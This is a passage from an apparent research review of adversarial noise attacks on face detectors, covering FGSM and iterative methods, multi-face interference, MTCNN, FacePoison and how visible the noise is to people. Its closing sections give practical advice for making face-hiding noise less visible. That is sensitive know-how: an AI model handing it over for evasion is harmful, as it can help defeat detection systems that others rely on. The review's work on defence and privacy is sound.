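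In another experiment, they used a network that resisted adversarial examples to build a training set with most of the fragile features removed. Ordinary training on that set produced a network that was much harder to fool.

Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples built without fragile features, and they did not claim that such features explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples built without them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

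Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Activating one feature then also activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can nudge many features at once so that their effects on one target add up, much as small pixel changes do in the linear account.

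Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small models that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Models with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training on adversarial examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and had no way to change it. FGSM images activated about 1.3 times as many features as clean images in the first layer but only 1.02 times as many in the last. An iterative attack activated 2.8 times as many in the last layer. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

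The two ideas may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples stop using fragile features, so they have fewer features to represent and those features overlap less. It still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

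## What changes when the target is a face detector?

A classifier assigns one label to a whole photo, so an attacker has only one decision to change. A face detector makes a separate decision about each candidate box, and many boxes can cover the same face. To use FGSM on a detector, an attacker has to combine these decisions into one loss, and a single step may not make the detector reject every box that covers the face.

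### Every box has to fail

Suppose 50 candidate boxes cover a face, and the noise has a 99% chance of pushing each one below the confidence threshold. If the boxes failed independently, all 50 would fail with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and the detector would still find the face in almost four photos out of ten. Real boxes share most of their pixels and tend to fail together, so the attack should succeed more often, but a high success rate per box can still leave many faces detected.

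Non-maximum suppression also makes the attack harder. If the noise eliminates only the highest-scoring box on a face, the detector no longer discards the next best box as a duplicate and reports it instead. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore targets all the candidate boxes, including those that non-maximum suppression would normally delete.

In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, the noise can also change which candidate boxes the detector considers, because the first network picks them from the photo. Li and colleagues ran the detector again after each small change and aimed the next change at the new boxes. One-step FGSM can't adapt like this because it uses only the gradient at the original photo.

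Detectors also look for faces at several sizes. In *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2018) attacked a detector called HR, which has 25 sub-detectors for different scales. More than one can find the same face, so the attacker has to fool every one that does.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, expected the resizing inside a detector to disrupt adversarial patterns. They still managed to hide a face from a Faster R-CNN face detector by adding faint noise to the whole photo. When they confined the noise to the face, it had to be slightly stronger. This was a single example, and they had already raised the detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes faces easier to hide.

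### One loss for the whole photo

The usual way to attack all the boxes together is to add up their losses:

L(x) = ℓ₁(x) + ℓ₂(x) + … + ℓ_T(x)

Here T is the number of boxes at all scales that cover a face, and ℓᵢ is the loss for box i. Li and colleagues counted a box as covering a face if its intersection over union with a detected face was at least 0.3.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

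∇L(x) = ∇ℓ₁(x) + ∇ℓ₂(x) + … + ∇ℓ_T(x)

Backpropagation computes this total in one backward pass, without working out each box's gradient separately. The attacker then takes the signs and multiplies by ε, as with a classifier. This gives one perturbation for the whole photo, however many boxes there are.

The perturbation is a compromise between the boxes. Each pixel value can only go up or down, so if two boxes need opposite changes, the one with the larger gradient at that point determines the direction of the change.

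The choice of loss affects which boxes win. For a single box, raising the loss for "face" and lowering the loss for "no face" produce the same noise. With several boxes they can produce different noise, because the two losses give the boxes different weights. If box i has a score sᵢ and a face probability pᵢ, then:

gradient of −log pᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ) · ∇sᵢ

gradient of −log(1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ · ∇sᵢ

The first formula gives very little weight to the boxes with the highest face probabilities. A box at 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while a box at 0.60 gets 0.40.

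Suppose those are the only two boxes on a face. Raising a certain pixel by one step raises the confident box's score by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.1. For the "face" loss, the gradient at that pixel is

−0.01 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.1 = +0.038

so FGSM raises the pixel and makes the confident box even more confident. For the "no face" loss, it is

0.99 × 0.2 − 0.60 × 0.1 = +0.138

and the attacker subtracts the sign, which lowers the pixel and weakens the confident box. The other box gains a little, so other pixels have to make up for that. Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used the "no face" version.

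Yang and colleagues found that an iterative attack works almost as well when its loss includes only the highest-scoring box on each face. On FDDB, a collection of 2,845 photos, this hid 93.8% of the detected faces, compared with 94.6% when the loss included every box. This probably works because the attack takes up to 40 steps, so after suppressing one box it can target the next. A one-step attack can't do this, so including every box would be safer.

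### When a photo has several faces

In group photos, the noise that hides one face can spoil the noise that hides the face next to it. Yang and colleagues call this problem instance perturbation interference.

They demonstrated it with artificial group photos, made by shrinking each of 50 faces to 30 by 30 pixels and pasting copies of it in a grid on a blank image. They then ran an iterative attack with an ε of 20 steps, using one combined gradient for the whole image. The attack hid every face when there was one per image. With 16 copies spaced 40 pixels apart, it hid 34% of the faces, and with 81 copies it hid 18.3%.

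The proposed explanation involves the receptive field, which is the area of the photo that can influence a given score in the network. Pixels near the centre of this area have the most influence, which falls off roughly like a bell curve towards the edges. The gradient for one face therefore has a strong centre and a long, weak tail that can reach neighbouring faces.

FGSM's sign function probably makes the tails more harmful. Wherever a neighbouring face's own gradient is weak, another face's tail can determine the sign, and FGSM then moves that pixel by the full ε. Yang and colleagues also tried DeepFool, an iterative attack that scales its changes with the gradient instead of taking signs. With 16 faces, its success rate rose from 67.5% to 99.7% when the spacing increased from 40 to 80 pixels. The same increase helped the sign-based attack much less, raising its success rate from 34% to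 37.5%, and it reached only 38.9% at 160 pixels.

The remedy is to confine each face's noise to its own region:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each face, using only the boxes on that face.
2. Set the gradient to zero outside a region around the face. Yang and colleagues used 80 by 80 pixels for small faces and 140 by 140 for large ones.
3. Add the cropped gradients together and take the signs.

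The attacker still has to compute the gradients on the full photo. Attacking a cropped face doesn't work reliably, because the detector also uses the area around the face.

In the 81-face images, this method hid more than 90% of the faces. A version that takes less computation hid 51%. It computes one combined gradient and then erases everything outside the face regions, but the tails from other faces still affect the gradient inside each region. The full method has some of this interference too, since 80-pixel regions overlap when the faces are 40 pixels apart.

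The differences were smaller on real photos. These are the percentages of faces that the detector still found:

| Photos | No noise | Whole-image noise | Combined gradient, cropped | Separate gradients, cropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDDB | 95.7 | 44.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| WIDER FACE, easy faces | 92.4 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 28.2 |
| WIDER FACE, medium faces | 90.7 | 50.7 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| WIDER FACE, hard faces | 77.3 | 45.9 | 29.3 | 23.6 |

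Yang and colleagues used 1,000 photos from WIDER FACE, a large public collection that includes many crowd scenes. Separate gradients helped on these photos but made no difference on FDDB, which has fewer faces per photo.

Interference between faces seems unlikely to fully explain why the whole-image attack left 44.1% of all faces in FDDB detectable. The photos have only 1.8 labelled faces on average, and the attack had always succeeded on artificial images with a single face.

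Computing a separate gradient for each face slows even a one-step attack, because a photo of ten people needs ten backward passes per step instead of one. Someone who wants to hide only their own face can leave the other faces out of the loss and run just one pass.

### Why a cascade is awkward to attack

MTCNN, a popular open-source face detector, splits the work between three small networks. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, describe how it works:

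1. MTCNN makes a series of smaller copies of the photo, each with about half the area of the one before.
2. The first network, P-Net, scans every copy with a window of 12 by 12 pixels and proposes candidate boxes.
3. Non-maximum suppression removes overlapping boxes, and MTCNN cuts out the remaining ones and resizes them.
4. The second network, R-Net, rejects more boxes and refines the rest.
5. The third network, O-Net, makes the final decision and locates five points on the face.

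With the usual settings, a box needs a score of at least 0.6 from P-Net and 0.7 from each of the other two.

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues write that FGSM-like methods are hard to use on the whole MTCNN system, and suggest that its cascade may make it robust. They don't explain the difficulty in detail, but judging by the design, one reason is that a gradient can't pass properly through the steps between the networks. A threshold either keeps a box or discards it, so the gradient of O-Net's score contains no information about how to stop P-Net from proposing a different box.

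Second, the networks process the face at different resolutions. MTCNN has to shrink the photo tenfold to fit a face 120 pixels wide into P-Net's window, so each pixel that reaches P-Net blends about 100 original pixels. R-Net receives the same face at 24 by 24 pixels, each blending about 25 original pixels. A fine pattern that fools R-Net may average out before it reaches P-Net, and because FGSM chooses only one sign per pixel, the same pattern has to fool both networks.

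But a box has to pass all three networks, so an attacker can hide a face by making every box fail at just one of them. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked only P-Net. They added up the losses from the three copies of the photo that mattered most for detection, because using every copy would have taken too much computing power.

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues made printed patches for a medical mask or the cheeks, and trained them for 2,000 rounds on photos with varying head positions and lighting. The patches made MTCNN miss the face much more often in video. However, they are plainly visible and did not work well on people outside the training photos. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faint noise, and the researchers did not measure how well MTCNN resists a one-step attack.

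Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, also attacked MTCNN through P-Net alone. Their loss is another sum, but over all the 12 by 12 windows that P-Net scored as faces in the original photo. They used an iterative attack to colour in glasses frames on digital photos of five people.

One test reversed the attack to keep the face detectable. Large plain frames cut P-Net's average face probability from 0.78–0.93 to about 0.5, and frames with an adversarial pattern brought it back up to 0.85–0.95. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an attacker with P-Net's gradient can control P-Net's scores without involving the other two networks.

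### A network trained to make the noise

Bose and Aarabi took a different approach. They trained a second neural network, called a generator, to produce the noise.

They began with a Faster R-CNN face detector and kept its parameters fixed. For each training photo, the generator produced noise, the detector scored the perturbed photo, and they used backpropagation through the detector to adjust the generator. They repeated this many times on each photo before moving to the next, because one adjustment per photo was not enough.

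The generator's loss has two parts:

L = ‖x′ − x‖² + λ · Σ max(0, face scoreᵢ − background scoreᵢ)

The first part of the loss is the squared length of the perturbation, which keeps the noise small. The second adds a penalty for every candidate box that still looks more like a face than background. (Bose and Aarabi print the two scores in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would reward face detections.) A box stops adding to the loss once its background score exceeds its face score, so training concentrates on the boxes that still score higher as faces.

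The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts. With λ at 0.0001, the generator hardly changed the photos, and none of them fooled the detector. With λ at 10, the noise was easy to see.

At a confidence threshold of 70%, the detector found 597 of 600 faces in the original photos but 3 after the trained generator had perturbed them. In the perturbed photos, it found 8 faces at a threshold of 50% and none at 99%.

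The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The photos were cropped around faces, so there was little chance of interference between neighbouring faces. Li and colleagues state that the generator was trained and tested on photos from the same collection, 300-W. Because the loss penalises the total length of the noise instead of limiting the change to each pixel, the result doesn't correspond to any particular ε.

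Bose and Aarabi timed FGSM on 1,000 images but give no detection rate for it, so their results don't show how well it works.

Li and colleagues later tried to reproduce the attack. They found no published code, so they rebuilt it from the description and tested it on a Faster R-CNN detector with the same kind of base network. They measured the results with a score they call data utility quality:

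DUQ = (true detections − false detections) ÷ number of real faces

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that reports more false faces than real ones scores below zero. This version of the attack lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.06 on 300-W, from 0.81 to 0.17 on a set of WIDER FACE photos, and from 0.55 to 0.12 on a third collection.

DUQ gives a lower limit on the share of faces still found, not the exact share, because false detections can only lower the score. So a DUQ of 0.06 means the detector still found at least about 6% of the faces. At the same 50% threshold that Li and colleagues used, Bose and Aarabi reported that the detector found 8 of 600 faces, or 1.3%. The rebuilt attack was therefore strong but clearly weaker than the original as reported.

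It also left visible artefacts on people's skin. Its photos scored 0.91 to 0.92 on SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, where 1 means identical. Li and colleagues' own attack scored 0.98 against the same detector. The gap could come from differences in their reconstruction, such as the choice of λ, so the original photos may not have had the same artefacts.

Li and colleagues' own attack took up to 200 steps per photo and lowered DUQ on 300-W to −9.07, which means about nine more false detections than true ones per real face. They wanted to ruin the face collections used to train face-swapping software, and false faces help with that. Someone hiding from a photo-tagging service gains nothing from false boxes, and a photo covered in them might attract attention.

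### Attacking the detector's internal features

The most thorough white-box results come from FacePoison, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) introduced in another paper with the main title *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*. FacePoison is also a defence against face-swapping software, which relies on a face detector to collect pictures of its victims.

FacePoison attacks the features from which a detector computes its scores, rather than the scores of individual boxes. A neural detector has a base network that turns the photo into features, which are arrays of numbers, and further layers that turn the features into boxes and scores. All the boxes depend on the same features, so an attacker who corrupts the features can damage every box without having to list the boxes. The attack also needs little adjustment for a new detector, because most face detectors use one of a few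 standard base networks.

The attack needs to know which features matter. At each step, FacePoison does the following:

1. It compares the last layer of features for the perturbed photo with the same layer for the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
2. It backpropagates from this similarity to three chosen layers. The gradient at each layer is an importance map, with large values for the features that contribute most to the similarity.
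3. It averages the maps over 30 copies of the photo with random pixels blacked out, so that they depend less on quirks of the particular network.
4. It multiplies each feature by its importance and adds up the results, with the most weight on the deepest layer. This sum is the loss.
5. It changes the pixels by a small gradient-sign step that lowers the loss, which weakens the important features and strengthens the unimportant ones.

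Zhu and colleagues allowed ten steps and set ε to 8. They note that attacks on general photos usually allow 16, and chose half of that because people are more sensitive to changes in faces.

They tested five neural face detectors on WIDER FACE images and reported the F1-score, which combines two percentages. Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that contain a real face:

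F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that finds half the faces and makes no false detections has an F1-score of 67%. The table shows the scores for the original photos, for photos with random noise, and for four iterative attacks adapted to target features:

| Detector | No noise | Random noise | Basic iterative attack | With momentum | With random transformations | Ada-DIM++ |
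| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetinaFace | 94.0 | 93.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| YOLO5Face | 98.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| PyramidBox | 98.7 | 98.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| S3FD | 98.0 | 98.2 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 53.0 | 3.9 |
| DSFD | 98.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 41.2 | 5.0 |

Random noise never changed a score by more than 0.3 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues compared random and gradient-based noise on the same detectors, a control that Wilber and colleagues' test of Facebook's older detector could not provide. Zhu and colleagues don't give the strength of the random noise for this table, but they describe it as equivalent to the adversarial noise in their face-swapping tests.

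The basic iterative attack is the closest of the four to FGSM, and it reduced all five detectors' scores to 1.7% or less. The momentum version carries over part of the previous steps' direction. The third version randomly transforms the image at each step, and Ada-DIM++ adds random changes to the image's frequencies and averages the gradients. These additions can make the noise less dependent on one model, but they often made it less effective against the detector it was made for. For example, S3FD still scored 53.0% against the version that uses random transformations.

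Zhu and colleagues also ran Ada-DIM++ on one layer at a time, and most of the damage came from attacking the deepest of the three. That alone brought DSFD down to 9.1%, compared with 5.0% when all three were attacked. Attacking only the shallowest left DSFD at 98.5%, almost the same as with no noise.

These results are hard to compare with Yang and colleagues' results on WIDER FACE, which look much worse because an ε of 20 still left about a quarter to a third of the faces detectable. The two tests used different detectors and measures, and the detectors' very high scores on Zhu and colleagues' unaltered photos suggest that those faces were easier to find. A low F1-score can also reflect false boxes, not just hidden faces.

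FacePoison is much slower than FGSM. Protecting every frame of a video took between 1.2 and 13.1 seconds per frame, depending on the detector. Zhu and colleagues also expect it to have little effect on older detectors that don't use deep neural networks, such as the one in the Dlib software. The scores in the table are all for white-box attacks, and noise made for one detector often worked poorly on another. A purification step also restored much of the detectors' performance.

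### The missing one-step result

These strong results all come from iterative attacks or a trained generator. Zhu and colleagues give the formula for FGSM but test only its iterative successors, and Yang and colleagues also use an iterative version. A limited search of preprints, including papers from 2025 and 2026, found no detection rate for one-step FGSM against any face detector.

One step will probably do worse than several. It can't respond when the candidate boxes change, and the gradient it follows may be a poor guide over the full distance. Lu and colleagues found that large steps along the raw gradient often stalled their attack. They switched to gradient-sign steps of a single unit on the 0–255 scale, and usually needed hundreds or thousands of them. They blamed the resizing of the image and the way the gradient changes from one small region of image space to the next. But they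 were looking for one pattern that would work across many video frames, which is much harder than hiding a face in one photo.

One step could still be enough for many photos, especially those with a single face that the detector barely detects. Zhu and colleagues have published their code, so this could be tested. Running their basic iterative attack with one step of size 8 would make it a one-step gradient-sign attack on the detector's features. Repeating the test with the summed box loss would give the missing figure for ordinary FGSM.

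## Why does the noise become visible as epsilon grows?

FGSM changes almost every pixel value in a photo by the full ε, even where the change hardly affects the detector. Doubling ε doubles the noise everywhere, including on smooth skin and clear sky, where people notice it most easily. Early tests on photo classifiers suggest that a larger single step gains the attacker very little, so the extra noise may not hide many more faces.

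### How much FGSM changes a photo

A common measure of noise strength is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared change. FGSM changes each number in the photo by either +ε or −ε, so every squared change is ε² and the RMSE is ε. The total length of the perturbation, or L2 norm, is ε√n for a photo of n numbers. Clipping and zero gradients make both figures slightly smaller.

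The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). A higher value means fainter noise:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ RMSE)

The L2 figures in this table are for a colour photo of 600 by 800 pixels, where √n is 1,200:

| ε | RMSE | L2 norm | PSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 48 dB |
| 2 | 2 | 2,400 | 42 dB |
| 4 | 4 | 4,800 | 36 dB |
| 8 | 8 | 9,600 | 30 dB |
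| 16 | 16 | 19,200 | 24 dB |
| 32 | 32 | 38,400 | 18 dB |

Each doubling of ε lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by about 6 dB. An iterative attack with the same ε usually produces an image with a higher PSNR, because many of its pixel changes end up smaller than ε.

Researchers sometimes use PSNR to argue that people can't see the noise, but they disagree about the cut-off. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* uses 40 dB, together with an SSIM of 0.985. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* uses 30 dB. FGSM noise with an ε of 4 misses the 40 dB cut-off, but even an ε of 8 just meets the 30 dB one.

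Image quality looks worse when measured by SSIM. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average SSIM scores of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at ε values of 8, 16 and 32. It doesn't describe the noise as imperceptible at any of these values.

Much of FGSM's noise contributes little to the attack. In the four-pixel example, the third pixel produced only 0.1 of the 1.2-point fall in the score, but a quarter of the squared error. The attack would still have hidden the face without changing that pixel, because the score would have fallen from 1.0 to −0.1. In a full-sized photo, if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, the half of the pixel values with the weakest gradients receives half the noise but contributes only about 20% of the predicted rise in the loss.

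### What the eye sees

FGSM sets the sign of the change separately for red, green and blue. With an ε of 8, a grey pixel of 128, 128 and 128 might become 136, 120 and 136, which is slightly pink. Its neighbour might become 120, 136 and 120, which is slightly green. Only two of the eight possible combinations of signs leave the pixel grey. This produces a coloured grain, which *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes as "very obvious to human perception".

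How visible the noise is depends heavily on the image beneath it. Winkler and Süsstrunk call this effect masking in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*. *GreedyFool* (2020) demonstrates it with changes of 100 steps in a 3-by-3-pixel window, which are easy to see in a smooth area but hard to see in a textured one. FGSM's noise therefore tends to show on a cheek or a clear sky and to be harder to see in curly hair or leaves.

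Vision researchers measure masking with contrast thresholds. Contrast here is the difference between the lightest and darkest parts of a pattern, divided by their sum. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which people reliably detect the pattern. *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses* reports thresholds for a grating of fine stripes, defined as the contrast at which people were right 75% of the time:

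| Background | Contrast threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.8% |
| Noise without detail close in size to the stripes | 1.3% |
| Noise with detail of all sizes | 10.3% |

The noise with detail of all sizes raised the threshold about 13-fold, but the noise without detail close to the stripes' size barely raised it. So a texture hides grain best when its detail is about as fine as the grain. Foliage should hide FGSM's noise better than a wall of large, plain bricks.

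A rough calculation relates these thresholds to ε. On a typical screen, brightness rises with about the 2.2 power of the pixel value. Around a mid-grey of 128, raising and lowering all three colour values by one step gives a contrast of about 1.7%, and eight steps give about 14%. If FGSM's noise formed stripes like those in the experiment, people could see it on plain grey at an ε of 1, and against the experiment's full noise at about 6. Its grain is irregular and usually much finer, so the real thresholds should be higher. Triantaphillidou, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) also note in *Contrast sensitivity in images of natural scenes* that researchers typically measure contrast sensitivity with simple artificial patterns, not photos.

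*Visual masking in natural scenes* describes an experiment with photos, in which people looked for faint striped noise in small patches of 30 natural images. The results gave a map of detection thresholds for each image. The thresholds varied with the patch's complexity, fineness of texture, sharpness and overall brightness.

Hair doesn't always hide the noise well. *CSF flattening due to the masking signal*, an HDR-VDP data set on the visibility of small striped patterns, includes thresholds for three parts of a portrait. The face masked the patterns moderately, but the hair hardly masked them because its pixel values were stuck at 0, leaving it without texture. In such an area, clipping removes FGSM's downward changes, while the upward ones leave faint specks on black. People are less sensitive to changes in dark areas, which may partly make up for the missing texture.

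The evidence on colour is mixed. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) weakens its noise less in blue than in red and green, on the grounds that people are less sensitive to shifts in blue. But *Determining Visibility Thresholds for Spatial and Spatiotemporal Chromatic Noise* (2019) reports no significant difference between the colour channels it tested. It also reports that sensitivity drops quickly as the noise gets finer.

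That drop is why viewing size matters. In the experiment with 30 photos, 85 pixels spanned 1.9 degrees of the viewer's field of vision, about 45 pixels per degree. The finest possible pattern, which alternates light and dark pixels, therefore has about 22 pairs of stripes per degree. Enlarging the photo to twice its width halves that to 11 and makes the grain easier to see. Moving twice as far from the screen has the opposite effect.

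Shrinking a photo also weakens the noise. If an app shows the photo at a quarter of its width and height, each screen pixel averages 16 original ones. When the noise in neighbouring pixels has unrelated signs, this averaging reduces noise of 8 steps to about 2. A perturbed portrait may therefore look clean as a thumbnail but grainy at full size.

### What happens when people look for the noise

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, asked people to spot altered photos of faces. They ran four black-box attacks on 500 pairs of photos. Black-box attacks repeatedly query a model instead of computing its gradient. These attacks targeted face recognition, not detection, and each altered a photo until the system no longer matched it with another photo of the same person.

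Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one. Each worker then labeled ten faces "altered", "not altered" or "can't tell". Eleven workers judged each face, and the majority answer counted. The test used 110 workers and 100 images for each attack. All the altered images came from successful attacks.

These are some of the results:

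| Attack | Size limit | Attack success | Correct verdicts | Average L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 12 | 85.2% | 47% | 4.7 |
| NES | 20 | 99.8% | 60% | 5.9 |
| NES | 50 | 100% | 82% | 9.1 |
| Bandits | 12 | 89.2% | 42% | 5.0 |
| Bandits | 20 | 99.8% | 54% | 6.7 |
| SimBA | 12 | 40.6% | 56% | 3.5 |
| SimBA | 20 | 97.8% | 59% | 4.8 |
| Square | 12 | 85.8% | 71% | 8.5 |
| Square | 14 | 93.0% | 60% | 10.0 |
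| Square | 20 | 99.8% | 97% | 15.0 |

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues call the size limit ε but don't say how they measure size, so their ε of 12 doesn't necessarily mean 12 steps per pixel.

The study treated 50% correct verdicts as guessing. No attack both succeeded every time and went unnoticed, though Bandits came close, succeeding 99.8% of the time while people's verdicts were correct 54% of the time. Noise seemed easiest to spot on bright faces with a lot of visible skin.

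The L2 norm poorly predicted what people saw. Square's perturbations at a limit of 14 had a larger L2 norm than NES's at 50, yet people were right 60% of the time for Square and 82% for NES. A measure based on SSIM closely tracked the L2 norm, so it added little information. If each percentage comes from 100 images, chance could shift it by about 10 points either way. That could explain why people seemed to do worse on Square when its limit rose from 12 to 14, but probably not the gap between Square and NES.

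Like FGSM, Square uses its full allowance on every photo, whereas the other attacks stop as soon as they succeed. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues think this is partly why Square was so visible.

Two newer studies limited the change to each pixel, as FGSM does. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 50 images to each of 330 people. The images were ten bird photos of 224 by 224 pixels, each shown unaltered and at ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. People mostly missed the faintest noise, but they identified most altered images at an ε of 4 or more, and over 80% at 8. Seeing five versions of the same photo probably made the noise easier to spot than it would be in a single photo online.

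The other study, in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), used photos of faces. The noise came from an iterative attack meant to stop image generators from learning a person's appearance. Twenty-six volunteers saw each original next to its altered copy and chose the altered one or answered that the two were the same. Each level of noise had 30 pairs, and so 780 judgements:

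| ε | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 35.0% |
| 8 | 60.8% |
| 16 | 88.3% |

The paper treats 35% as chance, since there were three possible answers. But "the same" was never correct, so a volunteer who saw no difference and said so every time would have scored zero. The 35% could therefore include some people who saw the noise. To find out, we would need to know how often volunteers chose the wrong photo.

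These results suggest that people looking for noise start to see it at an ε of around 4 to 8. Earlier estimates were higher. Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their 2016 experiments to an ε of 16 or less because they thought people would perceive such changes as slight noise, "if perceived at all". *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) puts the threshold for gradient-sign noise at about 15, based on example images.

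The 2015 paper also compares FGSM-style noise with noise from L-BFGS, a slower attack that concentrates its changes in some places. Both became visible when the average change reached about 15 steps, but by then the largest change in the L-BFGS noise was about 100. FGSM's average change equals its largest, so its noise becomes visible at a much lower ε.

The visibility of the noise also depends on the subject of the picture. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples and chose 16 as an imperceptible level by majority vote. Volunteers comparing faces on a screen picked out noise at that level 88.3% of the time. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a value that people accept for one kind of image may not suit another.

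*SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of adversarial images made without a fixed limit on pixel changes, and people easily told these images from authentic ones. Earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible, so researchers' own descriptions need checking as well.

Noise can also influence people slightly without making them misread the picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of one photo, with ε between 2 and 16, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People favoured the version that a neural network rated as more cat-like. The bias grew with ε but was only a few percentage points, far too small to hide a face from a person.

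### Why more noise gains so little

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested FGSM on ImageNet photos with ε values from 2 to 32. Raising ε across that range lowers the PSNR from 42 to 18 dB, but the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69%, so most of the increase in error had already occurred at ε = 2.

Their other 2016 paper, "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", extends the range of epsilon to 128. Accuracy stayed roughly level up to 32 and then slowly fell to almost zero. By then the noise had made the photos unrecognisable to people too, and so useless for sharing.

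FGSM levels off because it relies on the gradient at the original photo, and that gradient becomes less reliable further away. Suppose a detector reports a face when its score is above zero, and the score changes like this as ε grows:

score = 2 − ε + 0.1ε²

The gradient at the original photo accounts for only the first two terms, so it predicts a score of −6 at an ε of 8. The actual score drops below zero at about 2.8, reaches its lowest point of −0.5 at 5, and rises above zero again at about 7.2. At 8 it is 0.4, so the detector finds the face, even though the attack had succeeded with less noise.

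An iterative attack can correct its course along the way. Kurakin and colleagues compared several attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network that was right about 78% of the time on unaltered photos. The table shows its accuracy under attack:

| ε | One step towards the least likely answer | Iterative, away from the true answer | Iterative, towards the least likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30.8% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
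| 4 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

The one-step attack did slightly worse at an ε of 16 than at 8, while the iterative attack with the same goal kept improving as ε grew and left almost no predictions correct. The choice of loss matters as well as the number of steps, because the iterative attack that only pushed away from the true answer gained little beyond an ε of 4.

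Newer iterative attacks need even less noise. Redgrave and Czajka used AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, on networks without any special protection. On the bird photos, an ε of 1, which people mostly didn't notice, cut one network's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%. On CIFAR-10 photos, which have only 32 by 32 pixels, a different network was still right 39% of the time at an ε of 1 and 6% of the time at 2. The difference may be partly because the larger bird photos give an attacker more numbers to change, but telling 200 bird species apart is also a harder task.

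These models are all classifiers, and a face detector might respond differently. But if a one-step attack fails at an ε of 8, these results suggest trying several smaller steps before adding more noise.

### Getting more effect from less visible noise

The simplest improvement is to use the smallest ε that works on each photo. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for testing attacks, includes a version of FGSM that searches for that value. A photo that needs an ε of only 2 has a PSNR 12 dB higher than at a fixed ε of 8.

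Starting low and working upwards is safest. On the invented curve above, someone who started at 8 would see the attack fail, try larger values, and miss the whole range that works. Testing the image after rounding to whole pixel values also makes sense, because rounding can remove a change of less than half a step.

#### Confining the noise to the face

An attacker can also crop the noise to the region around the face, as Yang and colleagues did. If that region covers a tenth of the photo, noise with an ε of 8 has an RMSE of only about 2.5 over the whole image, and the PSNR rises from 30 to 40 dB. Cropping removes the noise from the background, but the noise on the face is as strong as before. Viewers are likely to look at the face first, so the higher PSNR overstates the benefit.

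Cropping doesn't have to weaken the attack. It helped Yang and colleagues hide more faces, although Lu and colleagues needed slightly stronger noise.

#### Putting more noise where it shows less

A more selective method gives each pixel its own limit. If pixel value i may change by up to εᵢ, the best one-step change under the straight-line approximation is

δᵢ = εᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

and the predicted rise in the loss is the sum of all the εᵢ|gᵢ|. The attacker can therefore lower the limit on a cheek and raise it in a beard.

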